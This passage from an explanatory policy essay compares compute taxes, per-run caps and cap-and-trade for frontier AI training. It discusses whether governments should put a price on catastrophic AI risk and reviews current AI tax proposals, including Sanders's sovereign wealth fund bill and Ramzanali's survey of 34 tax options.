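A government could also combine the two by placing a modest charge on ordinary frontier runs and a hard limit on run size. Weitzman points out that a well-chosen combination does better than either one alone, because a pure tax and a pure cap are both special cases of it.

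The form of the limit also matters. A cap-and-trade scheme would let developers buy and sell permits for a fixed total amount of compute. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) proposes such a market to reward efficiency. If the danger comes from the largest single run, however, the market could make things worse, because one developer could buy most of the permits and use them on one run. A limit on each run would prevent that, but it would have to fall as software improves. With a threefold improvement each year, a limit of 10^29 FLOP would have to drop to about 10^28 within two years to hold capability constant.

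Developers may train models above the European Union's 10^25 FLOP threshold for "systemic risk". *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) defends this kind of threshold against a critic who argues that compute is a poor proxy for risk and that any fixed number soon becomes obsolete. It replies that the critic overlooks the purpose of such thresholds. That is a fair defence if exceeding the threshold only leads to closer scrutiny, but the criticism is stronger against a hard limit, because a mistake could stop a harmless training run or allow a dangerous one.

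### Should a government put a number on the risk at all?

People who favour using a numerical estimate argue that firms treat an unpriced risk as free. Rules that set no price still imply a value for reducing the risk. If a government makes a developer spend $500 million to remove a one-in-a-million chance of extinction, it has valued that reduction at no less than $500 million. Without an agreed figure, one agency might make a developer spend $5 billion on the same reduction while another refuses to require $10 million.

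The main argument against using an estimate is that officials can change it to suit their policy, as the first Trump administration did with the social cost of carbon. An estimate for AI that included harm to future generations would also depend heavily on the discount rate. Faivre and Cen list political capture among the risks of taxing AI. Weitzman suggests that a price set by a government agency may be more flexible than a limit set by legislators, but that the agency may be more likely to give in to special interests.

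Lobbyists can also win exemptions from a cap or weaken a safety standard, and those changes may be harder to notice than a lower published number. The risk of manipulation is therefore a better reason to publish a range and the assumptions behind it than to have no estimate.

A badly set tax could do harm. *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake*, from the technology policy think tank ITIF, argues that a US tax on compute would slow productivity growth and push investment abroad without slowing AI worldwide. It doesn't discuss catastrophic risk, but if a $1 billion charge only moves a training run to a country with weaker safeguards, that risk remains and may increase, and the United States collects nothing. A strict cap or an expensive safety rule could also push runs to such countries.

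### How current proposals set their rates

No recent proposal for an AI tax appears to base its rate on an estimate of the harm from misuse, accidents or loss of control. Most are about jobs, public revenue, data centres or who owns the gains from AI.

Senator Bernie Sanders's American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would impose a 50% tax on AI companies with at least $200 million in annual gross receipts. Companies would pay it in newly issued shares, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026), a critical account in a libertarian magazine. This would give the government half of each company. Sanders expects the fund to hold $7 trillion, and paying out 5% of that each year would give every American about $1,000. The bill covers computer makers as well as frontier developers, so two companies with the same value would owe the same amount even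 if only one trained dangerous models. The government's representatives on company boards might improve safety, but that would not depend on the tax rate.

Representative Greg Casar's AI Tax and Work Protection Act would tax certain uses of AI, especially those that lead to job cuts, and spend the money on helping workers, according to Thomson Reuters' *Experts Unpack Proliferating AI Tax Proposals*. Irwin and colleagues prefer a tax on tokens to one on FLOP because they want the tax to track the economic value that AI displaces. If a company produces the same 1,000 tokens with half the computing, its FLOP tax falls by half even though the tokens displace just as much value.

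Ramzanali's Vanderbilt University survey, *34 Ways to Tax AI* (2026), lists options ranging from water fees for data centres to a tax on layoffs, and recommends no single approach. Its stated aims include raising revenue, making data centres bear the costs they impose on communities, discouraging layoffs and speculative investment, and checking corporate power. None of its 34 headings is a tax on catastrophic risk. In *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here*, Gordon and Patel complain that the debate turned to which tax to adopt before lawmakers had settled what they wanted to achieve.

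A few tax proposals start from a harm. Faivre and Cen describe one by Falk and Tsoukalas for a corrective tax on automation. Falk and Tsoukalas argue that a firm that replaces its workers ignores the sales other businesses lose when those workers spend less. Ramzanali's list also includes a tax on data centres' emissions. A government could base the rate of that tax on the social cost of carbon.
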